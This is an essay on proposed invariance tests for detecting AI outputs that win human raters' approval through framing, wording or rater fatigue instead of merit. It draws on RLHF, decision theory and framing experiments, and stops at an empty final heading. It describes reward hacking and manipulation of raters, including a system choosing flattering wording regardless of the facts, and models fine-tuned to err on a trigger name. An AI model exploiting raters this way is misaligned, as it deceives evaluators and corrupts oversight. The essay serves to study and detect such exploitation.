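# Sensitivity to framing, order and evaluator state as a sign of exploited judgment

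## What does the proposed test say?

Sensitivity to framing, order and evaluator state is a proposed warning sign that an AI system has won a person's approval by means other than merit. Developers train and check AI systems partly on the judgments of people, called evaluators or raters, who read the systems' outputs and say which are good. A rater's recorded judgment, or verdict, can be a choice between outputs, a score, or an acceptance or rejection. A rater may approve of an answer because it is right, or because it is long or flattering, or because the shift is nearly over. The proposed test is to vary things that should not matter, such as the wording, the order of presentation and the rater's tiredness, and check whether the rater still approves.

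### How human verdicts train AI systems

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) breaks into three steps. First, raters compare two responses to a prompt (or score a single one), and each comparison yields a preference label recording which response the rater preferred. Second, a separate reward model learns to predict those labels. Third, developers fine-tune the language model to score as high as possible on the reward model.

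A common way to fit the reward model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives every output $x$ a number $r(x)$ and sets the chance that a rater prefers $x$ to $y$ at

$$\Pr(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

Nothing in the formula refers to merit. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, the best-fitting $r$ gives the longer answer a bonus of about one unit, and fine-tuning pushes the language model towards longer answers. *Echo-N1* (2025), a paper on humanlike and empathetic chatbots, reports a similar problem. A reward model that scored how humanlike replies were, without their context, performed reasonably when tested on its own. When the developers optimised a chatbot against it, the replies became more natural on the surface but less logically consistent. Only a reward model that also took the context as input was usable for training.

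Human labels are no longer the only source of training signal. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without human labels roughly matched its human-supervised counterpart on average. The assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human feedback may become less central but point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still rely on it.

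A developer can check a rater's verdict on a maths problem against the solution. No answer key exists for whether a reply is politically neutral, whether advice is appropriate, or whether a speculative research argument holds up, so wrong verdicts on these questions look the same as right ones. EleutherAI, an AI research group, warns that models trained to produce text that humans rate highly may learn to output pleasant stories that humans cannot tell from the truth. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) offers some direct evidence that raters reward the wrong things. Its evaluators treated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

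An output is an exploit if it wins a favourable verdict through features that do not bear on its merit. Optimisation against a flawed reward model can produce one without any scheming by the AI. Research on manipulation has had trouble measuring this sort of thing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) found neither a consensus definition nor reliable tools, and concluded that nobody could rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Newer definitions mostly describe how the target thinks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) says that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives emotional framing as an example of influence that works through peripheral cues instead of an argument's merits. Both descriptions seem right,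 but a developer cannot tell from a set of verdicts whether the evaluator scrutinised the evidence. The invariance test is appealing because it needs only the verdicts.

### The test

Let $J(c, d, p, s)$ be the probability that a rater accepts an output. The content $c$ covers the output's claims, its evidence and the steps that connect them. The description $d$ is the wording, layout and order of points used to present that content. The procedure $p$ is how the developer asks for the verdict, for instance whether the rater makes a choice or gives a score, and which of two outputs is shown on top. The evaluator state $s$ covers the rater's mood, tiredness and time pressure.

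Now fix a set $E$ of combinations of $d$, $p$ and $s$ that everyone agrees should make no difference. The sensitivity of the verdict on $c$ is the largest change in acceptance across that set:

$$\Delta(c) = \max_{(d,p,s),\,(d',p',s') \in E} \left| J(c,d,p,s) - J(c,d',p',s') \right|$$

The verdict passes if $\Delta(c)$ stays below a tolerance chosen in advance. Decision theorists call the $d$ part of this requirement description invariance and the $p$ part procedure invariance.

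Most of the difficulty is in choosing $E$. An earlier version of the notation appears in economics, in Salant and Rubinstein's *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008). There, a choice depends on a set of options $A$ and on a frame $f$, which is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples include the order of a list, a deadline, and a cap on how many options the person can seriously consider. They also warn that relevant context is not a frame. For example, a matchmaker who picks a different man for a different woman is not inconsistent. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, make the same point with someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. In the notation above, anything that bears on merit belongs in $c$, even if it looks like a detail of presentation.

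Dalton and Ghosal present Salant and Rubinstein's definition alongside a parallel one by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, whose "ancillary condition" is a feature of the choice environment that may affect behaviour but "is not taken as relevant". The second definition makes it clearer that someone has to decide what is relevant. This matters in an audit of raters because two auditors could decide differently and reach different results from the same data.

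The test also needs a second check, because a rater who accepts everything has zero sensitivity and passes. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026), which studies representations inside models rather than human raters, defines an invariant feature as one that stays the same under paraphrase and also distinguishes different meanings. For raters, this means that acceptance should stay steady when only the wording changes and drop when someone removes the evidence or breaks a step of the argument.

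### An invented example

Suppose 100 raters read argument A in an AI system's original wording, and 80 accept its conclusion. Another 100 read a neutral rewording, and 78 accept it. Argument B also persuades 80 of 100 raters in its original wording, but only 45 of 100 after a neutral rewording. The sensitivity is 2 percentage points for A and 35 for B, so with a tolerance of 10 points, A passes and B fails. Establishing that a rewording is neutral is a hard problem of its own.

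With groups of this size, the 95% interval around A's 2-point drop runs from a rise of about 9 points to a fall of about 13, so A's pass is provisional. B's drop is between 22 and 48 points, which chance can't reasonably explain.

The totals also don't show how many individual raters would change their verdict. If 80% of a population accept one version of A and 78% accept the other, that share could be as low as 2%, or as high as 42% if the rewording wins over the 20% who rejected the first version and loses 22% who accepted it. Goldin and Reck show that narrowing this range takes an assumption about how people respond. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they must opt in, and 65% do when they must opt out. If a default only ever moves people towards the default option, then 40% would agree under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% would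 follow the default. Under the same assumption, 45% would accept both versions of argument B, 20% would reject both, and 35% would follow the wording.

B does better on that breakdown than the raw drop suggests. Among the 65% of raters whose verdict does not depend on the wording, 69% (45 out of 65) accept the argument. This figure may not hold for everyone, because these raters may differ from the others in knowledge or in sympathy for the conclusion. Goldin and Reck devote much of their paper to this selection problem. B's failure shows that wording produced much of its support, but it does not show that B is a bad argument.

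The test also doesn't show which version is distorted. B's rating may have fallen from 80 to 45 because the original wording relied on a loaded word, in which case 45 is the accurate rating, or because the rewording obscured the key step, in which case 80 is. A could also be wrong even though its rating stayed steady, if it appeals to a mistake that most raters make regardless of wording.

### Where the parts come from

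No single paper appears to state the whole criterion. The formulation above is assembled from parts that people developed for other purposes.

Ghafouri and colleagues come closest to this test. They hold that a genuine preference should be consistent when equivalent questions are asked in different ways, and they propose checks across time, wording, presentation order and related items. In one dataset of harm ratings, the same rater's scores for two prompts they judged equivalent in meaning differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Suppressing a shutdown sounds, if anything, worse than ignoring an alarm, so the difference between the requests can hardly justify a score of 0.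 But Ghafouri and colleagues are asking whether the rater has a preference at all. They treat instability as a fault in the measurement, and their account doesn't involve anyone exploiting it.

A second part comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to find what a language model internally represents as true, even where its output contradicts this. An early method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. The probe could meet this condition by answering 0.5 to everything, just as a rater could be consistent by accepting everything, so the objective includes a further term to prevent it. In spring 2023 a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere added paraphrase invariance. They reasoned that a logically consistent person should give about the same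 credence to statements with similar meanings. So they grouped paraphrases into clusters and penalised the average variance of the probe's credences within a cluster. In the notation above, this is the variance of $J$ over $d$ alone.

The team found the results disappointing. They tested probes on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" did. They trained the probes on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether they could pick out true statements on Bob's hard ones. Averaged over all layers of the models, the best mixtures of terms scored 0.648, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.63 for a simple baseline that used only labelled examples. The team concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful", and they cite other work that found it unhelpful. They think the case for it is more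 likely to hold for more capable future models. None of this tests human raters, so it counts only mildly against the proposal, but it does show that a property truth should have can be of little practical help in finding the truth.

Informal writing on rationality applies the same reasoning to people. What is true generally does not depend on how it is framed (self-reference may be an exception), so a person who notices that a new frame changes their view has reason to suspect that their thinking was not aimed at truth, or was aimed badly. Everyone reasons in a frame-invariant way only within some range of questions, so manipulation can be defined as deliberately pushing a frame on someone that takes them outside that range. If this is right, raters who look stable on ordinary outputs may still be unstable on the unusual ones that optimisation finds, so an audit has to use those unusual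 outputs.

Of the three factors, evaluator state has the least precedent as something to vary in a test. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines manipulation to include cases where the human has adopted a faulty mental state or is under pressure from the AI, but it proposes no experiment that varies that state. Goldin and Reck suggest one for a different purpose. They propose putting some people under time pressure, which may make them follow the frame more often but is unlikely to change what they prefer.

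### Three claims to keep apart

People who find the test attractive could be relying on any of three claims:

- Instability is evidence of an exploit.
- Stability is evidence of legitimacy.
- Stability is required for legitimacy.

If failing the test is evidence of an exploit, passing it must be evidence against one, though the two can differ a lot in strength. Suppose that 20 of 100 approved outputs are exploits and 80 are sound, and that 60% of the exploits and 10% of the sound outputs fail the test. Then 20 outputs fail, and 12 of them are exploits, so a failure raises the probability of an exploit from 20% to 60%. Of the 80 that pass, 8 are exploits, so a pass lowers the probability to 10%. The strength of the evidence depends on the two failure rates. If training has already removed the fragile exploits, so that only 10% of those left fail, neither result changes the probability of an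 exploit.

Each failure rate can be wrong. Sound outputs can fail the test because raters are erratic. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same polite reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, though the reply seems unlikely to have exploited anything. Exploits can pass the test when the errors they cause are consistent. Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose the same way under every frame reveal what they prefer. They call this the consistency principle, and say it fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* raises a similar concern about consistency-based methods for models, which may break down where some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

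The claim that stability is required, by contrast, sets a standard for which verdicts should count, so a good correlation between instability and exploits would not establish it. One rater in Ghafouri and colleagues' data scored a chatbot's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer can reasonably be read as either balanced or evasive. A strict stability requirement would throw out both scores. Ghafouri and colleagues would keep them at reduced weight, reasoning that they still carry some information about what the rater cares about.

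## Why should a sound judgment not depend on how the question is put?

The case for the test comes from the theory of rational choice. Redescribing two options does not change them, so a person's reasons for preferring one, and therefore the preference, should stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), call this principle invariance: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They list it with three other principles behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Cancellation means ignoring any circumstance in which both options turn out the same. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Dominance means choosing an option that is better in one circumstance and at least as good in all the others. Many theorists reject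 cancellation and some have given up transitivity, but Tversky and Kahneman report that everyone accepts invariance, usually without stating it.

In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, first published in 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2012) describe procedure invariance as the requirement that strategically equivalent ways of eliciting a preference give the same result. For example, someone who would sell a painting for no less than $200 and a vase for no less than $100 should choose the painting if offered either one for free.

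### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) reported the best-known violation of description invariance in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that under Program A "200 people will be saved", while Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read that under Program C "400 people will die", while Program D had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although C is the same as A, and D is the same as B.

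A complete ranking places one of any two options above the other or treats them as tied. A student who ranks the certain programme and the gamble differently should choose the higher-ranked one in both versions. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment could not show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike and every student had a fixed ranking without ties, about the same share of each group should have chosen the certain programme. The actual figures imply that between 50% and 94% of students would have switched programmes with the wording.

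McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that someone who is indifferent between two options can choose differently under different wordings without error. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the average is indifferent between them. But if the certain programme saved even one more person, they would have to choose it under both wordings.

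The effect extends beyond students and invented diseases. The 1986 paper describes a study in which people compared surgery with radiation for lung cancer, using the same statistics presented as either survival rates or death rates. Radiation was favoured by 18% of those shown survival rates and 44% of those shown death rates. The framing affected experienced physicians no less than patients.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

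In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found a comparable failure of procedure invariance. They built pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1, for an average of \$3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2, for an average of \$3.94.

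In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safer bet about half the time but put the higher price on the riskier one in 88% of cases. Of the students, 127 (73%) put the higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

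Carelessness doesn't explain these reversals well. Students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. They also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they chose the safer bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if they didn't, so the reversals were not just cases of indifference. The pattern persisted among 14 students who received lengthy instructions and played the bets for real money, where the two rates were 32% and 5%.

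To see why no ranking fits, write $S$ for the safer bet, $R$ for the riskier one, and $m_S$ and $m_R$ for their prices. If the prices are accurate, each bet is exactly as good as its price. With $\succ$ for "better than" and $\sim$ for "exactly as good as", the student's answers imply

$$R \sim m_R \succ m_S \sim S \succ R$$

If someone prefers the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the riskier one, their judgments conflict. Assuming each bet is as good to them as its price, the higher price makes the riskier bet better than the safer one. But they also judged the safer bet better than the riskier one, which would make the riskier bet better than itself.

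Lichtenstein and Slovic think the two tasks involve different kinds of thinking. A person naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward for the bet's other features, while a person choosing has no such natural starting point. This would explain why a large prize raises the price people give a bet more than it raises their likelihood of choosing it. It also suggests a risk in treating scores from one group of raters and choices from another as measures of a single preference.

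### What is wrong with a reversal?

Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with one student who had chosen the safer of two bets three times out of three, but whose final prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one. He maintained that his answers were reasonable. The interviewer then took him through a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave a person poorer. The student buys the riskier bet for 550 points, swaps it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and sells that for 401. He ends up with no bet and 149 fewer points, and the interviewer can repeat the trades. The student conceded that his answers were inconsistent but could not decide which one to change.

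This is an anecdote about one person, but Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiments show people losing out without an interviewer leading them through the trades. They gave 150 students two decisions at once. In one, 84% took a sure gain of \$240 over a 25% chance of \$1,000. In the other, 87% took a 75% chance of losing \$1,000 over a sure loss of \$750. The 73% who made both of these choices ended up with a 25% chance of winning \$240 and a 75% chance of losing \$760. The two rejected options combine to give a 25% chance of winning \$250 and a 75% chance of losing \$750, which is \$10 better whatever happens, but only 3% chose that pair. When 86 other students saw the bets already combined, all of them chose the better combination. In a version with real payoffs and much smaller stakes, 60% still chose the worse combination.

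These examples show real errors by standards the students themselves accept, but they depend on one person making several choices whose results add up. Two raters who disagree after each seeing a different version of an argument have not lost anything in this way.

Tversky and Kahneman make a more general argument by analogy with eyesight. If two mountain peaks seem to change places in height as a traveller moves, at least one impression must be wrong, even if the traveller cannot measure the peaks. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because preferences have no objective standard like a mountain's true height. The analogy works better for some of the verdicts that AI developers collect. A proof is valid or invalid however someone words it, so if a rater accepts it in one wording and rejects it in another, one of those verdicts is wrong. But there may be no correct answer to whether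 a reply strikes the right balance between warmth and brevity.

Someone also has to decide whether two versions of a question are the same. Kahneman and Tversky's *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) applies the principle to versions that people recognise as equivalent when they see them together. Kahneman went further in a 2000 preface, quoted by McKenzie and colleagues, with a "lenient" version in which the decision maker considers both problems and decides whether their differences justify different choices. If they don't, and the choices differed anyway, the decision maker has been inconsistent by their own standards, and no expert has to rule on whether the problems are truly equivalent.

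This suits an audit of raters quite well, since the auditor can show a rater both versions afterwards and ask whether they differ in any way that matters. But the answer is another human judgment, and a rater who has just approved a flattering version might defend the approval by claiming that some difference matters.

### Invariance as a criterion of welfare

Welfare economists usually use what people would choose to judge whether a policy makes them better off, but this standard gives two answers when choices depend on the frame. Salant and Rubinstein collect, for each set of options, everything a person would choose under at least one frame. For someone whose choice in the disease problem changes with the wording, this collection contains both programmes.

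Bernheim and Rangel (2009) turn the idea into a criterion of welfare. They count $x$ as better than $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, under any admissible condition. If $C(A,f)$ is what the person chooses from the options $A$ under frame $f$, and $x\,P^*\,y$ means that $x$ counts as better, the criterion is

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(A,f)\ \text{for every admissible } (A,f) \text{ with } x,y \in A$$

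This ranking can't be circular if people always choose something. The student in the interview preferred the safer bet to the riskier one. His prices imply that he would also take the riskier bet over 500 points, and 500 points over the safer bet. Suppose he must pick one of the three. If he picks the safer bet, he has chosen it while 500 points were available, so 500 points no longer counts as better. Picking either of the others would rule out one of the other comparisons in the same way.

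The criterion avoids contradictions by leaving two options unranked when choices between them conflict, and one contrary choice is enough. Suppose a rater prefers answer X to answer Y in nine settings but picks Y in a tenth, at the end of a long shift. Neither answer then counts as better. If the auditor excludes the end-of-shift choice, X counts as better. An auditor who kept only that choice would conclude the opposite from the same data. In general, excluding conditions can only add rankings, and excluding all but one means accepting whatever the person chose under that condition.

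Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst exclude choices when separate evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options or failed to take them in. For raters, a failed comprehension check might count as such evidence. The rule seems sensible, but it requires evidence beyond the verdicts themselves.

### Preferences with gaps in them

In Bernheim and Rangel's account, gaps appear in a person's ranking because their choices conflict. McKenzie and colleagues argue that the gaps often exist before the person chooses. Invariance requires a single answer only if the person's preferences are complete, and McKenzie and colleagues see no good reason why a rational person's preferences should be. Someone might value a hat at between \$10 and \$20 without having an exact sum at which they are indifferent between the hat and the money.

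Their main example involves options scored on two attributes. Suppose a rater scores answers on accuracy and clarity, and thinks a point of accuracy is worth somewhere between two and three points of clarity. (The attributes in the original example have no names.) Let $w$ be the weight on accuracy, so that an answer with accuracy $a$ and clarity $b$ is worth $wa + b$. The advantage of an answer scored (5, 5) over two alternatives is

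$$(5w+5)-(4w+6)=w-1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (5w+5)-(4w+7.5)=w-2.5$$

The rater's values put $w$ between 2 and 3. Throughout that range, (5, 5) has a positive advantage over (4, 6), so it is the better answer. Its advantage over (4, 7.5) runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the rater's values don't determine which of those two is better.

The rater is not indifferent between those two answers. If they were tied, any improvement to the first would make it the better one. Suppose someone tidies a sentence and raises the first answer's score to (5, 5.1). Its advantage over (4, 7.5) still runs from −0.4 to 0.6, so the rater's values still do not rank the pair. If the rater's choice changes with the wording of the question, neither choice goes against anything the rater values.

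In the same example, the excuse applies to an answer with an accuracy of 4 only if its clarity is between 7 and 8, where the rater's values don't rank it against (5, 5). A rater who picks (4, 6) over (5, 5) because of the wording has made a mistake by the rater's own values. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion uses only the choices, so it gives no ranking in either case and cannot distinguish the two.

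Conflicting values can also make a judgment change with the framing. McKenzie and colleagues cite Sartre's student, torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. Someone with two such commitments and no rule for weighing them may reasonably see the problem from a different side when it is described differently. Raters who must balance safety against helpfulness could be in a similar position.

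In a footnote, McKenzie and colleagues separate these cases from one in which a best option exists but the person lacks the capacity to work it out. That is a better description of a rater facing a hard proof. The rater may be quite reasonable in being unsure, and wavering may be a fair sign of the difficulty, but a wrong verdict is still wrong. So the objection from incomplete preferences does much more to excuse unstable verdicts on style, tone and trade-offs than unstable verdicts on matters of fact. (Their other objection, that a speaker's choice of words can itself carry information, is about whether two wordings are equivalent in the first place.)

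It isn't clear how much of the framing effect in the disease problem comes from incomplete preferences. Many people may have no settled view on whether to give up saving some people for certain for a chance of saving everyone. An experimenter could roughly estimate this by improving one programme in small steps until the wording stopped making a difference. If wording still mattered when one programme saved far more people on average, people would have to be unsettled over an implausibly wide range of trade-offs, and error would be the better explanation.

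### Do people regard their own reversals as mistakes?

Kahneman and Tversky claimed in 1984 that people who gave conflicting answers to the disease problem were typically puzzled and wished to be consistent. This matters for the lenient version, which relies on people's own judgment. But as McKenzie and colleagues point out, Kahneman and Tversky reported no data on it. Frisch (1993) found that, of the participants who changed their answer with the wording, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said afterwards that the two versions should be treated the same. The rest did not think they had made an error.

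McKenzie and colleagues add three surveys from a manuscript in preparation. In one, participants considered a doctor who could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick. Just over half thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording. Reading an argument for description invariance, an argument against it, or both made no significant difference.

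A second survey had people rate ground beef labelled "85% lean" and ground beef labelled "15% fat", and 45% rated the two differently. When they saw the labels side by side and could revise their ratings, only 15% of participants did, mostly to make them match. People who had rated the beef differently averaged 6.4 on an 11-point scale of how reasonable it is to do so, just above the midpoint of 6. Those who had rated it the same averaged 3.3. After reading arguments for and against invariance, only 2% changed their ratings of the beef.

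The third survey used a modified disease problem and showed everyone both versions. The certain programme had 71% support when the wording was about lives saved and 55% when it was about deaths. About 20% of participants changed their choice in the direction of the framing effect. When asked to rate how reasonable it is to answer the versions differently, on a scale from −3 to 3, these participants averaged 1.3 and everyone else averaged 0.1. Arguments again had almost no effect. These results cover only the 53% of participants who passed a difficult comprehension question.

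The disease survey is the most relevant to incomplete preferences. In the beef survey, people judged how lean the beef was compared with other beef on the market, and a label might reasonably tell them something about that. In both surveys, people who had just been inconsistent were the most inclined to call inconsistency reasonable. They may have answered differently because of a considered view, or they may have been defending what they had done, and we cannot tell which from the ratings.

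Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), however, asked people which axioms of rational choice they wanted to follow, and found that many revised lottery choices that broke those axioms. McKenzie and colleagues cite this study as taking a different approach with "rather different results". It supports the idea that people can recognise some inconsistencies as mistakes, though rules for choosing between lotteries differ from a rule about rewording. Together, the studies make it hard to maintain that nearly everyone wants to obey description invariance. They do not show that the principle is wrong, since people can be mistaken about what is reasonable.

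### What a violation shows

If two versions of a question are equivalent and a rater's verdicts on them differ by more than random variation, no single complete ranking produced both verdicts. At least one verdict is wrong if the question has a correct answer, but if the answer depends on values, the rater may have made an error or may have had no settled preference to report. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of eliciting them produce different orderings. To distinguish an error from an unsettled preference, an auditor has to find out what the rater values, or at least show the rater both versions and ask.

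An unsettled preference is still a problem for training. The Bradley-Terry model gives every output a single number, so it learns a complete ranking even if the raters had none. An AI system that controls the wording can win every comparison that the raters' values do not settle. In the example above, the system could get either (5, 5) or (4, 7.5) approved by choosing how to describe it. The winning output would be an exploit even though the rater had made no mistake.

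## When do two wordings of an argument say the same thing?

The invariance test depends on someone first deciding that two wordings are equivalent. In the invented example, argument B lost 35 points after a rewording meant to be neutral, and the loss counts against B only if the rewording was neutral. A rewriter who cuts reasons along with rhetoric may make a sound argument fail the test, and one who leaves a loaded phrase in place may let an exploit pass.

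The usual standard is logical equivalence, which holds when each of two statements entails the other. "85% of patients survive for five years" and "15% of patients die within five years" meet this standard. Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing effects and rationality* that every statement has infinitely many logical equivalents. For example, a cup that is a quarter full is also "twice as full as a 1/8-full cup", though most listeners would wonder why the speaker chose that wording.

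Sameness of meaning is a stricter standard. Geurts (2011), as summarised by McKenzie and colleagues, applies a substitution test to the disease problem. If two phrases mean the same thing, swapping one for the other in a longer sentence should not change that sentence's meaning. But "it is good that 200 people will be saved" seems to contradict "it is good that 400 people will die".

Sher and McKenzie propose a different standard, information equivalence. Two wordings meet it if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that a difference in meaning matters to rationality once two wordings meet this standard. Information equivalence is the hardest of the three standards to check, because it depends on how people usually talk.

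### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie start from the fact that a listener can learn from a speaker's choice of what to say. If statements A and B are logically equivalent, they support the same conclusions, but "the speaker said A" and "the speaker said B" are different facts and can support different conclusions. Sher and McKenzie suggest that experimenters had overlooked this by treating a description as if they could implant it directly in a participant's head.

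The rest of the argument is a short piece of probability. Let $C$ be some relevant background fact, for instance that a new treatment works better than the standard one. Suppose doctors are more likely to say "85% survive" when $C$ is true than when it is false. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds of $C$ for a patient who hears those words:

$$\frac{\Pr(C \mid \text{“85\% survive”})}{\Pr(\text{not-}C \mid \text{“85\% survive”})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{“85\% survive”} \mid C)}{\Pr(\text{“85\% survive”} \mid \text{not-}C)} \times \frac{\Pr(C)}{\Pr(\text{not-}C)}$$

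In an invented example, the patient starts with a 50% probability of $C$, and doctors choose the survival wording 90% of the time for a better treatment and 60% for a worse one. Hearing "85% survive" should raise the patient's probability to 60%, and hearing "15% die" should lower it to 20%. If doctors do talk this way, a patient who likes the treatment more under the survival wording has made no error.

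Two experiments that Sher and McKenzie published in 2006 suggest that people both leave such clues and pick them up. In one, the experimenter gave each participant a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the cup that had started full than those asked for a half-full one. Participants didn't know the purpose of the experiment, so they probably weren't guessing what the experimenter wanted.

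The other experiment built on a finding by Duchon and colleagues (1989) that people playing supervisors gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a background description of either a very impressive or a very unimpressive team, then asked them to describe its record to a manager. Participants mentioned successes more often for the impressive team. So a manager who hears about 30 successes has some reason to think the speaker rates the team highly.

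Neither experiment shows that these inferences cause framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues describe a more direct test by Leong and others (2017), in which one group valued a basketball player more highly after reading that he "made 40% of shots" than after reading that he "missed 60%". A second group estimated how well a typical player shoots, and gave lower estimates after reading the "made" version. A third group read both figures for the player, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. They valued the player more when that person had read the "made" version, even though they had both figures themselves. In another experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect for the player but the usual effect for a medical treatment. They seem to have resisted the framing because they knew what is typical in basketball.

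If framing effects come from inferences about the speaker, they should shrink when the speaker had little choice of words or had a motive to mislead. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested both predictions in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants. Making the relationship between speaker and listener competitive instead of collaborative consistently reduced the effect. Restricting the speaker's choice of frame reduced it only occasionally, mostly when the same participants saw both frames. An auditor who assigns wordings at random also removes the speaker's choice, so telling raters about the random assignment may not stop them from drawing inferences from the wording.

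Raters can also draw inferences from grammar. The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" asserts equality but treats boys as the standard. Holmes, Wu and colleagues studied such sentences in *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (2026), which reports two preregistered experiments with 1,593 participants. In the first, 597 people read a report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths. Three of its sentences used either boys or girls as the standard. Participants then chose which group is naturally more skilled and copied out the part of the report that had influenced them most.

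Among the 29% who cited none of those sentences, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% did when girls were. The difference was smaller among those who cited at least one (51% against 29%). A difference also appeared in part of the second experiment, which used groups without a known maths stereotype. There, 65% of participants judged children from Montana more skilled than children from Wyoming when Montana was the standard, and 43% did when Wyoming was.

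Holmes and colleagues also tested how well participants could infer a fictional journalist's beliefs from sentences of this kind. In the first experiment, people who favoured the group used as the standard got 80% of these questions right on average, and everyone else got 70%. The more perceptive readers were therefore somewhat more likely to be swayed. An auditor who keeps only the most stable raters could remove some of the better readers.

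Holmes and colleagues call this a sensible response to what the grammar communicates. The grammar is fair evidence of what the writer believes, but much weaker evidence about who is better at maths, especially in a report that had just presented data showing equality. The question also made participants choose one of the two groups. They could report low confidence, but those who thought the groups equal may have used a faint hint to choose.

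Suppose an AI system trained on approval has learned to write "85% survive" whether or not the treatment beats the alternatives. Both probabilities in the first fraction on the right of the formula are then 1, so the wording carries no information about $C$. A patient who assumes that the system chooses words as a doctor would will still move from 50% to 60%. The patient's habit of inference is reasonable, but the system benefits from it without providing the evidence that would justify it. An auditor can test for this by giving the system strong and weak cases, as Sher and McKenzie did with research teams, and checking whether its wording varies with the facts.

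### Is the disease problem a fair test?

Information leakage explains the disease problem less well. Both programmes appear in the same frame, so a defender of this explanation has to show why describing outcomes as lives saved would favour the certain programme over the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues know of no one who has shown this. Other critics argue instead that the two versions do not describe the same programmes.

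Kühberger (1995) noticed that "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400 people, while the description of the gamble covers every outcome. When he added to the certain option that 400 people will not be saved, the framing effect disappeared. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports that deleting outcomes from the description of the gamble also changes the effect radically.

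But Kühberger's addition, which completed the description, could have removed the frame as well as the ambiguity. Fisher (2020), in *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension*, notes that negating a positive word, as in "not be saved", mixes positive and negative wording, which might by itself weaken a framing effect.

Mandel (2014) argues that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". On this reading, the certain programme saves at least 200 people, while the gamble saves 200 on average. In the other version, at least 400 people die under the certain programme, while 400 die on average under the gamble. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible on average could then reasonably prefer the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, as most of Tversky and Kahneman's students did. McKenzie and colleagues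 find the "at least" reading implausible for gambles over money, where similar framing effects occur.

These objections leave the size of any real error in the disease problem uncertain. An auditor can take two simple precautions against them by stating both halves of every statistic and writing "exactly" where the number is exact. After four decades, researchers still dispute whether a pair of one-sentence descriptions are equivalent, so the equivalence of a page of argument and its rewording would probably be open to dispute too.

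### Can a frame bring a real reason into view?

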